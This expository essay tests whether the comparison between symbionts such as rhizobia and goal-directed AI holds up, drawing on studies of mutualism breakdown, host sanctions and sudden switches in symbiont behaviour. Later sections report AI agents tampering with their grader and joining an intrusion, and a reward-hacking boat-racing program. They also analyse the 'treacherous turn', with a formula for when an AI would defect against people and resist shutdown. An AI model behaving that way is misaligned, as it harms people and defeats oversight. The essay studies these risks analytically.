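# Where the comparison between symbionts and goal-directed AI systems fails

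## The comparison and the terms it uses

Symbiosis is the close, lasting association of organisms of different species. Since the nineteenth century, writers have compared the way people and machines might live together to partnerships between species, and the comparison is now common in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. It supports the argument that an AI system that depends on people for electricity, chips, repairs and permission to operate has reason to keep those people well. According to the same argument, a system that later gets all this without people loses that reason and may begin to harm them, as some organisms begin to harm the partners they live with.

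Many writers argue only the first half. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites several. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects people who remain indispensable to keep their bargaining power, and the economics writer Noah Smith thinks there may be well-paid work for most humans even if AI does every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni's own bargaining model supports the second half, unless the AI has enough alignment, meaning it acts for human interests even when it is not forced or rewarded to do so. Barnett, whom Mohseni also mentions, doubts the second half on the grounds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

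### Legumes and their bacteria

Peas, beans and other legumes need nitrogen, which is scarce in most soils. Soil bacteria called rhizobia can turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, a form the plant can use. The bacteria enter a root, and the plant grows a small swelling, called a nodule, around them. There, the bacteria supply the plant with ammonia in exchange for carbon compounds. When the nodule dies, far more bacteria return to the soil than entered the root.

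The rhizobium is the symbiont, an organism that lives in close, lasting association with another species, whether it helps or harms that species. The plant is the host, the larger partner. In the comparison with AI, the host is usually humanity. Parasites are symbionts too, so *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* strongly discourages using "symbiosis" to mean a partnership that benefits both species, as many people do.

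A mutualism is a relationship between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. In parasitism, one side gains and the other loses. Biologists measure these gains and losses in fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism leaves. Fitness is a poor measure of what people want from AI, so Mohseni uses each side's payoff instead, still compared with what that side would get without the partner. This is a demanding standard, because a peace that both sides prefer to fighting is not a mutualism if one of them would have been better off had they never met.

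Suppose a mutation disables a rhizobium's nitrogen-fixing genes. The bacterium can still enter a root, since other genes handle entry, and it can take the plant's carbon without supplying ammonia in return. If it multiplies faster as a result, it is a cheater, a variant that gains an advantage over others of its own kind by giving its partner less. A strain that fixes no nitrogen but gains no advantage from this is defective rather than a cheater.

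Legumes could in principle defend themselves against poor strains of rhizobia by keeping them out or by giving them less once they are inside. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017) showed that peas can only do the second. They admit fixing and non-fixing strains alike, then give fewer resources to the nodules that fix no nitrogen. This is a sanction, meaning any loss imposed on a partner because it gave too little. Westhoek and colleagues reserve the term "partner choice" for screening before the relationship starts, but some biologists use it more widely. A wider sense is more useful for AI, since a customer can replace one model with another after months of use. Partner choice here therefore means picking better partners before or during an interaction and leaving worse ones. Leaving can also be a sanction, if the partner loses by it.

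Where such defences fail, the result may be mutualism breakdown, in which a mutualism ends because one partner becomes a parasite or leaves. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) raise the possibility that some plant lineages lost the ability to form nodules because bacteria exploited the plants too heavily.

When people say that rhizobia "turn" on a plant, they are describing a cheating variant becoming more common than a cooperative one, not a single bacterium changing its conduct in response to an opportunity. The worry about AI, by contrast, is usually that a single system will defect, meaning that it stops cooperating in order to gain at its partner's expense.

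### Selection and goals

The cheating variant becomes common by natural selection, which requires only that individuals differ (variation), descendants resemble their predecessors (heredity), and some variants leave more descendants than others (differential reproduction). Suppose a non-fixing strain starts as one bacterium in a thousand and leaves ten per cent more descendants per generation than its rivals. After about 73 generations, it makes up half the population. This happens without planning, and the host may have no time to adapt. Rhizobia can divide within hours, as *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out, while a legume generation takes months or years.

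None of these conditions involves genes, and neither does the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of selection. In its simplest form, which assumes that offspring are exactly like their parents, the equation sets the change in a trait's average value over one generation equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses this generality to apply the same rule to AI. AI systems differ in their abilities and aims. Developers build new versions from old ones or imitate a rival's, so systems form lineages, or lines of descent, whose members share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a training recipe. Users adopt some systems far more than others. Hendrycks gives web browsers as a parallel. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built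 on the same technology as its competitor Chrome.

That much seems right, but the conditions establish only that selection will happen, not which traits it will favour. Rhizobia would meet all three conditions whether the plant starved idle nodules or fed every nodule equally, but selection would favour idleness only in the second case. Hendrycks therefore needs the further premise that competition between companies and between armies will reward deceptive and power-seeking systems. Selection can favour other traits in a different environment. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model people who restore helpful systems first after a failure, and find that selection can then favour helpfulness while AI still depends on people to restore it.

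Selection explains which systems become common, but the argument about AI also involves reasons and aims, which belong to a single system. An AI system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues some outcome across varied situations. A chess program is a narrow example, since we can guess its next move in a position it has never encountered by assuming that it is trying to win. This assumption implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. Mohseni likewise treats AI preferences as a summary of what systems reliably do.

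AI systems have already behaved this way. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An observer would have predicted this better by assuming that the agents sought a high grade than by assuming that they sought what the grade was meant to measure. The goal we infer from a system's behaviour may differ from the one its makers intended. Hendrycks gives an older example, a boat-racing program that went round in circles hitting the same three targets because hitting targets scored points and the designers had forgotten to reward finishing.

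By this loose standard, even a pea plant has something like a goal. But it lacks foresight, which means choosing an action by predicting its consequences, including unfamiliar ones. A plant that cuts off an idle nodule is responding to a shortfall that has already occurred.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed, partly as satire, that machines were a new kingdom of life and would one day rule. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it. He argued that machines would treat people kindly, as people treat their livestock, because machines would depend on people to feed them, mend them and build their young.

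Livestock complicate the argument that dependence protects the weaker side. Farmers depend on sheep and look after the flock, but they also eat the sheep. Butler saw the difficulty and replied that machines could not eat us. Still, dependence gives the stronger side a reason to keep enough of the others alive and working, and we can infer little from this about how well any of them will live. The dependence on which Butler based his hope was also temporary. Machines were entirely dependent on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which people were eager to give them. Two paragraphs later in the same letter, Butler calls for "war to the death" against every machine.

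The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used the comparison for a more practical purpose, mainly to argue for a research programme in shared computers, better memory and easier languages. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree's ovaries. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while people set the goals and judged the results. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 15, 10 or 500 years before then.

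Licklider opens with the fig and its wasp and borrows their interdependence, but he leaves out the plant's sanctions against the wasp. Westhoek and colleagues list fig wasps, along with yucca moths, among the insects whose host plants impose sanctions by aborting flowers that hold too many eggs or too little pollen.

Thirty years later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin focused on how the terms of the relationship could change. In *Artificial Life* (1990), they observe that computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms need human beings to create them, and call this a symbiotic relationship. At first, people would redesign artificial organisms to benefit both sides, but later the organisms might control their own designs and become autonomous. Farmer and Belin thought the outcome could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".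 They concluded that people should shape the drives of such organisms, and keep them out of weapons, while people still control their design.

Hendrycks uses the comparison mainly as a warning. He asks whether each of the mechanisms that biologists use to explain cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, works while humans have something to offer. Kin selection, in which animals help relatives who carry the same genes, would make AI systems favour one another. Group selection would favour mixed teams of humans and AI only if the humans added something to them.

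Both uses continue in recent papers. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a "conditional mutualism" under governance, and lists what AI systems still need from people, including data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) describe a user who relies on a chatbot until they can no longer find things out without it, while the chatbot gathers information through them. Their use of "parasite" differs from the biological one because the gains and losses are in information and skill, not in number of descendants.

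### How to test the analogy

Since the same body of biology has supported such different conclusions, counting the likenesses between an AI system and a symbiont will not decide between them. The likeness has to hold for whatever produces the biological result. Testing the comparison therefore means stating the biological finding as exactly as the evidence allows, identifying the mechanism that produces it and the conditions that mechanism needs, and then checking whether AI meets those conditions.

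Legumes keep trading with rhizobia, even though mutation keeps producing strains that give nothing, because the plants sanction those strains. For sanctions to work, the plant must detect how much nitrogen a nodule yields and control something the bacteria need. The loss must also fall on the strain that failed to deliver, or cheating would still benefit it. Finally, the plant must have better nodules to fall back on. Underwood and Poole found that mediocre strains largely escape punishment when they occupy most of a plant's nodules. These conditions raise questions about AI that can be investigated: whether people can tell a system that serves them from one that only appears to, whether withdrawing a model from use changes what its successors are like, and what customers can switch to if every available system has the same fault.

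Partner choice works only if the chooser can judge quality in advance and the signals of quality are hard to fake. Testing a model before release resembles partner choice, and withdrawing it after bad conduct resembles a sanction, so evidence that either partner choice or sanctions work in nature does not automatically support the other.

If people cannot sanction an AI system, the legume case gives no reason to expect the system to stay helpful. That does not mean the system will exploit them, since something else, such as alignment, might keep it helpful, or it might have no use for anything people own. The alarming arguments also depend on mechanisms and conditions, and if one of those conditions fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect harm, but harm is still possible.

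Four differences between symbionts and AI systems come up most often. Symbionts such as rhizobia cannot plan, whereas an AI system with foresight might cooperate for as long as cheating would be punished and then stop. People design AI systems and decide which ones to copy, so the relationship is closer to domestication, in which one species controls another's reproduction. The number of agents matters because a cheater gains an advantage over others of its own kind, and it is unclear who those others are when thousands of copies run on the same weights. Repetition matters because some partners behave well only so that others will keep dealing with them. Reef fish that visit cleaner fish to have parasites removed, for example, can avoid a cleaner that has bitten them. A victim left unable to respond to a betrayal cannot punish it in this way.

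The comparison also needs the term leverage, meaning the ability to withhold what a partner needs or to penalize it. Sanctions and partner choice both depend on leverage, which can decline even if no one's intentions change. A plant has leverage over the rhizobia in its nodules because it supplies the carbon they live on. People have leverage over AI systems because they supply chips, power and labour, but they are using AI to automate the work of providing all three, which could reduce that leverage.

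## Checking the biology: how often partnerships turn into exploitation

The pessimistic half of the comparison depends on the claim that organisms which help their partners tend to exploit them when they get the chance. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since selection can favour cheaters, and *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) describes breakdown as "ever likely" on these grounds. Bacteria should be the most prone to exploitation, because they have enormous populations and short generations. Several groups of biologists have tried to test this expectation by counting how often exploitation has actually evolved.

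### Exploiting, leaving and dying out

In *Pathways to Mutualism Breakdown* (2006), Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished between a partner becoming a parasite, a partner leaving, and both partners dying out, which some early models of mutualism predicted. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) also distinguishes between leaving for a new partner and leaving to live without one. A plant that replaces one root fungus with another still depends on fungi, but a plant that catches insects for its nutrients may not.

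It also matters which partner leaves. The fear that AI will stop needing people corresponds to the symbiont leaving or becoming a parasite. People giving up AI would correspond to the host leaving.

### Counts from family trees

Most of these changes happened long before anyone could observe them, so biologists infer them from family trees. They compare the genes or proteins of living species to work out how the species are related, record how each one lives now, and reconstruct how their ancestors probably lived. If a single parasite sits among dozens of close relatives that all help their hosts, the simplest explanation is that its ancestors also helped their hosts and its lineage later became parasitic.

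In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011) inferred 72 changes of lifestyle on an evolutionary tree of 350 bacterial species from 20 phyla, the broadest groups of bacteria. Only two led out of mutualism, one to parasitism and one to life without a host. Comparing those two with all 72 makes mutualism look a little safer than it is, because most of the changes started from other lifestyles and could not have been breakdowns of mutualism. A better comparison is with the dozen or so times that mutualism arose on the same tree, nine times from free-living ancestors and three times from parasites. Two losses are still few against twelve gains, but two cases cannot show whether mutualism more often ends in parasitism or in life without a host.

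The same paper also examines 14 well-studied partnerships more closely and finds a clearer pattern. Four had broken down in at least some lineages: those involving bacteria that make antibiotics on the bodies of ants, bacteria in the guts of stinkbugs, rhizobia, and the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, which lives in squid. In all four, the bacteria had gone back to living freely. This was easy for them because they already spent much of their lives outside a host. Bacteria that have lost the genes for independent life cannot leave their hosts in this way.

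Sachs, Skophammer and Regus found so little evidence of mutualists becoming parasites that they considered the theory of runaway cheating refuted. That conclusion is too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that shifts to parasitism may happen but not last, because the new parasites die out or change again. An evolutionary tree built from living species would contain little trace of such shifts.

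A larger study gave less clear-cut results. In *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists*, Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues (2013) used 405 kinds of bacteria, nearly all from the phylum that includes rhizobia and many disease-causing species. They inferred 38 origins of mutualism, but only two reversals to parasitism and three to free living. These figures come from their preferred reconstruction, which combines two statistical methods. Separately, the two methods gave the following results, averaged over many versions of the reconstruction.

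| Method of reconstructing ancestors | Mutualist to parasite | Mutualist to free-living |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes (parsimony) | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Bayesian sampling | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Combined likelihood and Bayesian | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Every method shows that mutualism arises far more often than it ends. Whether it ends more often in parasitism or in a return to free living depends on the method, with parasitism more common in two of the three separate methods. The returns to free living also fall at uncertain points on the evolutionary tree, so Sachs and colleagues could not rule out that none of them happened.

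In Sachs and colleagues' analysis, mutualist lineages also appeared to die out faster than they split into new ones. Estimates of extinction from living species are very uncertain, and the researchers treat this result with caution. If it is right, reversals may be rare partly because mutualist lineages do not last long enough to produce many. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant difference between the rates at which mutualists become parasites and parasites become mutualists.

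The two shifts to parasitism that the tree supports well produced the plant pathogens *Pseudomonas syringae* and *Agrobacterium*. Both seem to have acquired their genes for attacking plants from other bacteria. They became harmful after gaining this new ability, rather than by giving their partners less and less, as in the usual account of cheating.

The review *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum* (Drew, Stevens and King, 2021) also judges that mutualists rarely become parasites and more often return to living without a host. This judgement relies on comparative studies like these, so it is not independent evidence. The review describes a probable exception in *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. It seems to descend from bacteria that helped ticks, but it now infects mammals, including people, and mainly harms them rather than ticks.

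### Plants that gave up their fungi

Hosts also abandon partnerships, and the best count of this comes from plants. Most plants have arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi in their roots, which collect phosphorus and other nutrients from the soil for the plant and receive carbon in return. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) uses records of this partnership for 3,736 species of seed plant. The common ancestor of these plants almost certainly had the fungi, and most lineages have kept them for more than 350 million years. Plants gave them up entirely about 25 times, an estimate with a standard deviation of nearly eight across versions of the family tree.

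These losses lasted only where the plant had another way to get nutrients. Many of the plants had switched to a different partner, such as another kind of root fungus or nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others got nutrients without a partner, for example by trapping insects or growing dense clusters of fine roots. Some plants, including members of the cabbage order, lost the fungi without having any such substitute, but all these cases arose within the last 30 million years, which is recent on this scale. In some lineages the substitute came first and made the fungi unnecessary, while in others the fungi were lost first and the surviving plants quickly evolved a substitute.

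The figure of 25 is a minimum, because Werner and colleagues counted only plants that stopped partnering with every fungus of this type and then persisted for a long time. They did not count plants that dropped one fungal species and kept others, or plants that suspend the partnership for a while in rich soil. Errors in the records are a smaller worry, since the main results held even when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the reports were wrong.

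Werner and colleagues list parasitism among the substitutes, and some of the plants in this group take nutrients from other plants or from fungi. A count of hosts that left the partnership therefore includes some that became exploiters.

This evidence supports one premise of the argument about AI, that dependence holds partners together and a partner with another source of supply may stop cooperating. It gives much less support to the next step, in which a partner that no longer needs the other stays and exploits it.

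### Breakdown at close range

Evolutionary trees that cover whole phyla miss changes among closely related strains. In *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation*, Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in the rhizobia of a small wild legume, *Acmispon strigosus*, at ten sites along 700 kilometres of California. They took 85 samples of the bacteria, each grown from a single colony, and gave each one to seedlings of the same inbred plant line. They then compared these seedlings with others that had received no bacteria.

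Of the 85 samples, 73 formed nodules, fixed nitrogen and improved the plant's growth. Six formed nodules but did not help the plant grow by fixing nitrogen. The other six did not reliably form nodules. Gano-Cohen and colleagues inferred from the bacteria's family tree that the bacteria had lost nitrogen fixation three or four separate times and the ability to form nodules five times.

At this scale, strains that had left the partnership with this plant by losing the ability to form nodules were about as common as freeloaders, which form nodules and take the plant's carbon but fix no nitrogen. The numbers are small, and up to three of the six useless samples may descend from bacteria that had only recently gained the genes for entering roots. If so, those samples did not evolve from helpful strains.

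We also can't tell from the samples how common bad partners are. When the researchers sampled from soil, they chose pale nodules because these seemed more likely to contain poor strains. But the samples could also undercount bad partners. The biologist Jeremy Yoder points out in *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (The Molecular Ecologist) that strains that stopped cooperating and now thrive elsewhere in the soil would not turn up near the plant's roots.

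All the uncooperative strains sat at the tips of the tree, which means they arose recently and had not founded old lineages. One explanation is that mutation keeps producing them and selection keeps removing them. But an earlier study of some of the same bacteria found useless strains that were more common than helpful ones within their populations, so uncooperative strains may do well for a time.

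Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Megan Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that her field had exaggerated the danger. Gano-Cohen and colleagues present the repeated losses they found as evidence of that danger. Part of the disagreement comes from using "breakdown" both for a strain losing its cooperative trait and for the partnership between the two species ending. Strains can lose the trait many times while the partnership continues, as seems to have happened in California, where most of the strains around the plant's roots still fix nitrogen.

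Another part comes from the word "cheater". *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), by Emily Jones, Maren Friesen and colleagues including both Frederickson and Sachs, reviewed dozens of studies and found that researchers had often applied the word to any partner that gave little or took a lot. The team proposed that cheating must raise the cheater's fitness above the average for its own population and lower the partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population, as Friesen explained to MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site. The team found many poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them met both conditions.

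This means that a list of bad partners is weak evidence of exploitation, but it does not show that cheating is rare. Friesen said that cheating might well be widespread and that earlier studies had simply failed to prove it. The same caution applies to AI. A chatbot that gives poor answers is a low-quality partner, but it resembles a cheater only if those answers help it, or systems like it, to spread.

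### What keeps partners cooperating

Cooperation is easiest to explain when an organism helps its partner by doing what it would do for itself anyway. The bacteria on the ants' bodies make antibiotics that keep disease out of the ants' fungus gardens. The bacteria probably benefit too, because the same chemicals suppress rival bacteria. A strain that stopped making them would harm itself as well as the ants. Biologists call this a by-product benefit. It cannot explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen, since this uses energy they could put into growing and reproducing, and they do it only inside the plant.

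A symbiont that uses its own resources to help its host can also benefit automatically, because a healthier host may have more to give in return, without having to identify which symbiont helped. Natural selection favours helpers in this way only if the return reaches the individual that helped, or its relatives. That would fail in a legume that fed all its nodules equally, because a legume usually carries many unrelated strains, and those that didn't help would share the gain. Automatic returns are more reliable where hosts pass their symbionts on to their own offspring.

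Legumes avoid this problem with sanctions. Toby Kiers and colleagues tested for these in soybeans in *Host Sanctions and the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism* (2003). They prevented a normally nitrogen-fixing strain of rhizobia from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air around it with a mixture of argon and oxygen. They did this with whole plants, half of a plant's root system and single nodules. Rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could.

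The design rules out some other explanations. Both groups of bacteria belonged to the same strain, so inherited differences between strains could not account for the result. In the tests on half the roots and on single nodules, the rest of the plant still received nitrogen, so a starving host alone could not explain why the idle bacteria did worse. The plant seemed to be reducing their oxygen supply. Even so, a cheating strain could lose half its reproduction and still outreproduce a strain that fixed nitrogen, if the energy it saved would otherwise more than double its reproduction.

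The Californian samples showed the same pattern. Strains that helped the plant more tended to have heavier nodules, with a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. However, nodule weight only roughly indicates how many bacteria a nodule will release, and the earlier study of some of these strains found no such correlation.

Sachs, Skophammer and Regus count sanctions as a form of partner choice, which they think is probably the main force that maintains bacterial mutualisms. They stress that a host can reward good strains and punish bad ones only if it keeps them apart. Legumes do this with nodules, and stinkbugs may do it with small pouches in the gut. In a survey they cite of 124 stinkbug species, only species with these pouches had the partnership with *Burkholderia* bacteria, and some species with pouches lacked it. This is a correlation. Other biologists give automatic returns a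 larger role. Partner choice and automatic returns are hard to tell apart in experiments, because the better partner ends up with more in both cases.

### Why partner choice needs some bad partners

Partner choice has a weakness of its own, which Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, worked out with a mathematical model. Earlier models had asked whether choosy hosts make symbionts more cooperative. Foster and Kokko let the choosiness evolve as well. In their model, each individual's fitness depends on what it spends and what it gets back:

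host fitness = (1 − *a*) + *x* · *p*<sub>A</sub> · *b̄*(*c*) − *g* · *c*

symbiont fitness = (1 − *b*) + *y* · *p*<sub>B</sub> · *a* · *q*(*b*, *c*)

Here *a* and *b* are the amounts that the host and the symbiont invest in helping, *c* is how choosy the host is, and *g* is how much the host loses per unit of choosiness. *b̄*(*c*) is the average helpfulness of the host's symbionts after it has favoured the better ones. *q*(*b*, *c*) is how well the host treats the symbiont, which rises with the symbiont's helpfulness, and more steeply when the host is choosier. Finally, *x* and *y* are the value of help to each side, and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the strength of the automatic returns.

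Choosy hosts favour helpful symbionts, so the unhelpful ones disappear over the generations. Once all the symbionts are equally helpful, being choosy no longer raises *b̄*, and its only remaining effect in the host's equation is negative. Hosts that accept any symbiont now do better, so choosiness declines. New cheaters can then spread, and cooperation collapses, first among the symbionts and then among the hosts.

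Even a small drawback to being choosy can outweigh its benefits when bad strains are rare. Suppose that being choosy reduces a plant's offspring by 2 per cent and always protects it from a bad strain that would reduce them by 20 per cent. Choosiness then benefits plants on average only if more than one in ten would otherwise get a bad strain. In the simulation that ended in collapse, choice was reducing host fitness by less than 2 per cent when cooperation among the symbionts disappeared.

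A steady supply of poor partners prevents cooperation from collapsing. Foster and Kokko added symbionts of mixed quality from an outside population in each generation. When these newcomers made up one symbiont in 100,000, cooperation died out. At one in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 it was stable. Mutations that made some symbionts less helpful also stabilised cooperation. The repeated losses of nitrogen fixation in California could be supplying poor partners in the same way. If so, the failure of individual strains helps to preserve the partnership as a whole.

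The result holds only where choosing between symbionts lowers a host's fitness, and nobody has measured that loss well in nature. Symbionts may also vary for reasons other than cheating. If some do badly because of where they live, choosing between them remains worthwhile. People who test AI systems face a similar pressure to stop running tests that never find anything, but unlike a population of plants, they can foresee what might happen if they stop, and keep testing.

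### What a borrower can take from this

It is fair to say that long-established mutualisms seldom turn into exploitation. The 14 closely studied partnerships are good evidence that mutualisms more often end with one partner leaving. The evolutionary tree of 405 bacteria does not settle the question, because the result depends on the method used. Either way, the step from "AI no longer needs us" to "AI will exploit us" does not match what symbionts usually do. Few of the plants that lost their fungi lasted long without a substitute, which suggests that being left could still be very bad for people who had come to rely on AI.

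Family trees show little about how fast a change happened, because a branch may cover millions of years and the change could have taken most of that time or a tiny part of it. Experiments show that it can be quick. Drew and colleagues report that under strong selection microbes can change within a handful of generations, and they describe a bacterium living in amoebae that evolved towards parasitism in the laboratory when it had to spread between unrelated hosts. Microbes can also leave a partnership quickly. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025) describes bacteria that needed each other's amino acids and survived severe stress by becoming self-sufficient.

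Evolutionary trees can also fail to show a temporary harmful phase. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) simulates plants and fungi whose terms of trade evolve, and many of the simulated pairs went through a period of parasitism before reaching a stable mutualism. In nature, such a period might not show up in an evolutionary tree, however much it harmed the hosts.

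The low rate of exploitation also comes from a selected group of partnerships. Sachs and colleagues cite models in which a mutualism between bacteria and a larger host begins only if the host can already prevent exploitation. If those models are right, biologists have been counting how often policed partners turn into parasites. That rate would be a poor guide to partners that nobody can police, which are the kind the argument about AI mostly concerns.

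## Can the partner plan ahead?

Family trees record the results of natural selection, which has no foresight. A cheating strain of rhizobia spreads only if its members are already leaving more descendants than their rivals. An AI system with foresight could begin to exploit people because it predicts that exploitation will now succeed. This difference affects how strongly a partner's good record supports the expectation that it will keep cooperating.

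### How a cheating strain spreads

Suppose that one bacterium in a million is a cheater, and that cheaters leave 5 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After *n* generations it is about 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> / 1,000,000, and the cheaters draw level when this reaches 1:

*n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283

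Cheaters stay rare for most of that time. They make up about one in 7,600 bacteria after 100 generations and 1.7 per cent after 200. The rise from 1 per cent to half takes about 94 generations. If a generation took a day, the whole process would last about nine months, and someone who regularly tested a few hundred bacteria would find cheaters roughly three months before they made up half the population.

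The calculation leaves out chance. In the standard model of population genetics, a new mutant with a 5 per cent advantage has only about a one-in-ten chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants, so the same mutation may have to occur several times before it spreads.

Bacteria also cannot accept a loss now for a later gain, so natural selection favours a step towards cheating only if that step increases reproduction when it occurs. Suppose that a successful cheater needs two mutations, and that the first on its own reduces reproduction by 5 per cent. After 100 generations, the bacteria with the first mutation have fallen to about 0.6 per cent of their original share, which leaves few in which the second could occur, however much the two together would increase reproduction. Cheating can still evolve without planning. In a very large population, both mutations sometimes occur in one lineage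 before the first dies out. Bacteria can also acquire whole sets of genes from one another, as the ancestors of *Pseudomonas syringae* and *Agrobacterium* seem to have done.

Selection's lack of foresight can also make a partner more dangerous. A strain that has a 5 per cent advantage now will spread even if its success eventually kills the plants it lives on. A planner in the same position could foresee the loss and hold back, which may preserve some partnerships that selection would destroy.

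### How a planner decides

Consider an AI system that can either go on cooperating with people or try to take what it wants from them. Let *C* be the value it places on cooperating, *W* the value of trying and winning, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *p* its estimate of the chance of success. If winning is worth more to it than failing, the attempt looks better than cooperation when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

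With *C* = 40, *F* = 0 and *W* = 100, the threshold is 0.4. At *p* = 0.3 the attempt is worth 30, so the system cooperates. At *p* = 0.5 it is worth 50, so the system defects. Its values are the same in both cases, and it can defect even if nobody has seen it or any similar system cheat before. The rise in *p* might come from a better understanding of people, access to more computers, or people handing over a job they used to do themselves.

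Years of good conduct at *p* = 0.3 are equally consistent with this system and with one that would never defect. More years at the same *p* would not help an observer tell the two apart.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. In his story, the AI's conduct even improves as it becomes more intelligent, so people conclude from experience that smarter systems are safer. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why the change might come at a particular level of capability. A system gets more from trade than it could take by force until it reaches that level, when force may start to bring more. A capable enough system can also resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. Both raise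 *p*, and the second may also raise *F*, since a failed attempt no longer has to end in shutdown.

The formula also suggests ways to keep a planner cooperative. Doubling the value of cooperation, *C*, to 80 raises the threshold to 0.8. Penalties that lower *F* to −100, with *C* still at 40, raise it to 0.7. Alignment works differently, because an aligned system values winning against people (*W*) less than cooperating with them. If *W* is below *C*, and failing is worse than either, no chance of success is high enough to make trying to win worthwhile.

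Penalties work only if failing would set back the system's goals. Bostrom describes an AI that is indifferent to its own termination because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. If failing is worth 38 to such a system and the other values stay at 40 and 100, the threshold drops to about 0.03.

All these figures assume a single chance to defect. A system that expects *p* to rise may keep cooperating even when *p* is well above the threshold, because it gains from cooperation in the meantime and will have better odds if it defects later. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to gain from cooperating, which lowers *C* and therefore the threshold. *C* also depends on whether the two sides will deal with each other again.

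A treacherous turn can happen without pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being useful and pleasant. Later it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. In terms of the formula, a new option with a higher *W* has appeared. Before that discovery, the AI had no secret plan for a search to find.

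### Sudden switches without foresight

Evolved partners can change abruptly without planning ahead. Some go from protecting their hosts to killing them within about an hour. Certain viruses insert their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome and lie dormant there, so the bacterium copies the virus's genes every time it divides. One of them, lambda, lives in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and protects it from infection by other lambda viruses. While lambda is dormant, a viral protein called the repressor keeps the genes that kill the cell switched off. If something damages the bacterium's DNA, the cell's emergency response makes the repressor cut itself in two. The virus then makes about a hundred copies of itself and bursts the cell.

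The phage lambda gives a healthy host some protection but kills a damaged one. Pessimists expect similar behavior from an AI that no longer needs people.

Other switches depend on population size. *Pectobacterium carotovorum*, which causes soft rot in potatoes, can live on a plant without doing much harm. Each cell releases a small signalling molecule that builds up as the population grows. Above a certain concentration, the cells all begin to make enzymes that break down the plant's cell walls. Biologists call this quorum sensing. A few bacteria attacking alone would probably set off the plant's defences without overcoming them, so strains that wait do better. Like Bostrom's AI, these bacteria do little harm until they are strong enough to attack.

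Neither switch involves a prediction. The squid's glowing bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, also uses quorum sensing, and a sparse culture will light up if a researcher adds the signalling molecule. The bacteria respond to the molecule whether or not they are numerous. Selection produced this response over many generations in which a high concentration usually meant a large population.

Lambda can respond to some things its ancestors never encountered. For example, the synthetic antibiotic ciprofloxacin ends the virus's dormancy because the drug damages DNA, and lambda's ancestors already responded to DNA damage. But if a laboratory worker is about to sterilise the flask with steam, the virus stays dormant because the DNA has not yet been damaged. A planner that knew what the steriliser was for would try to get out first.

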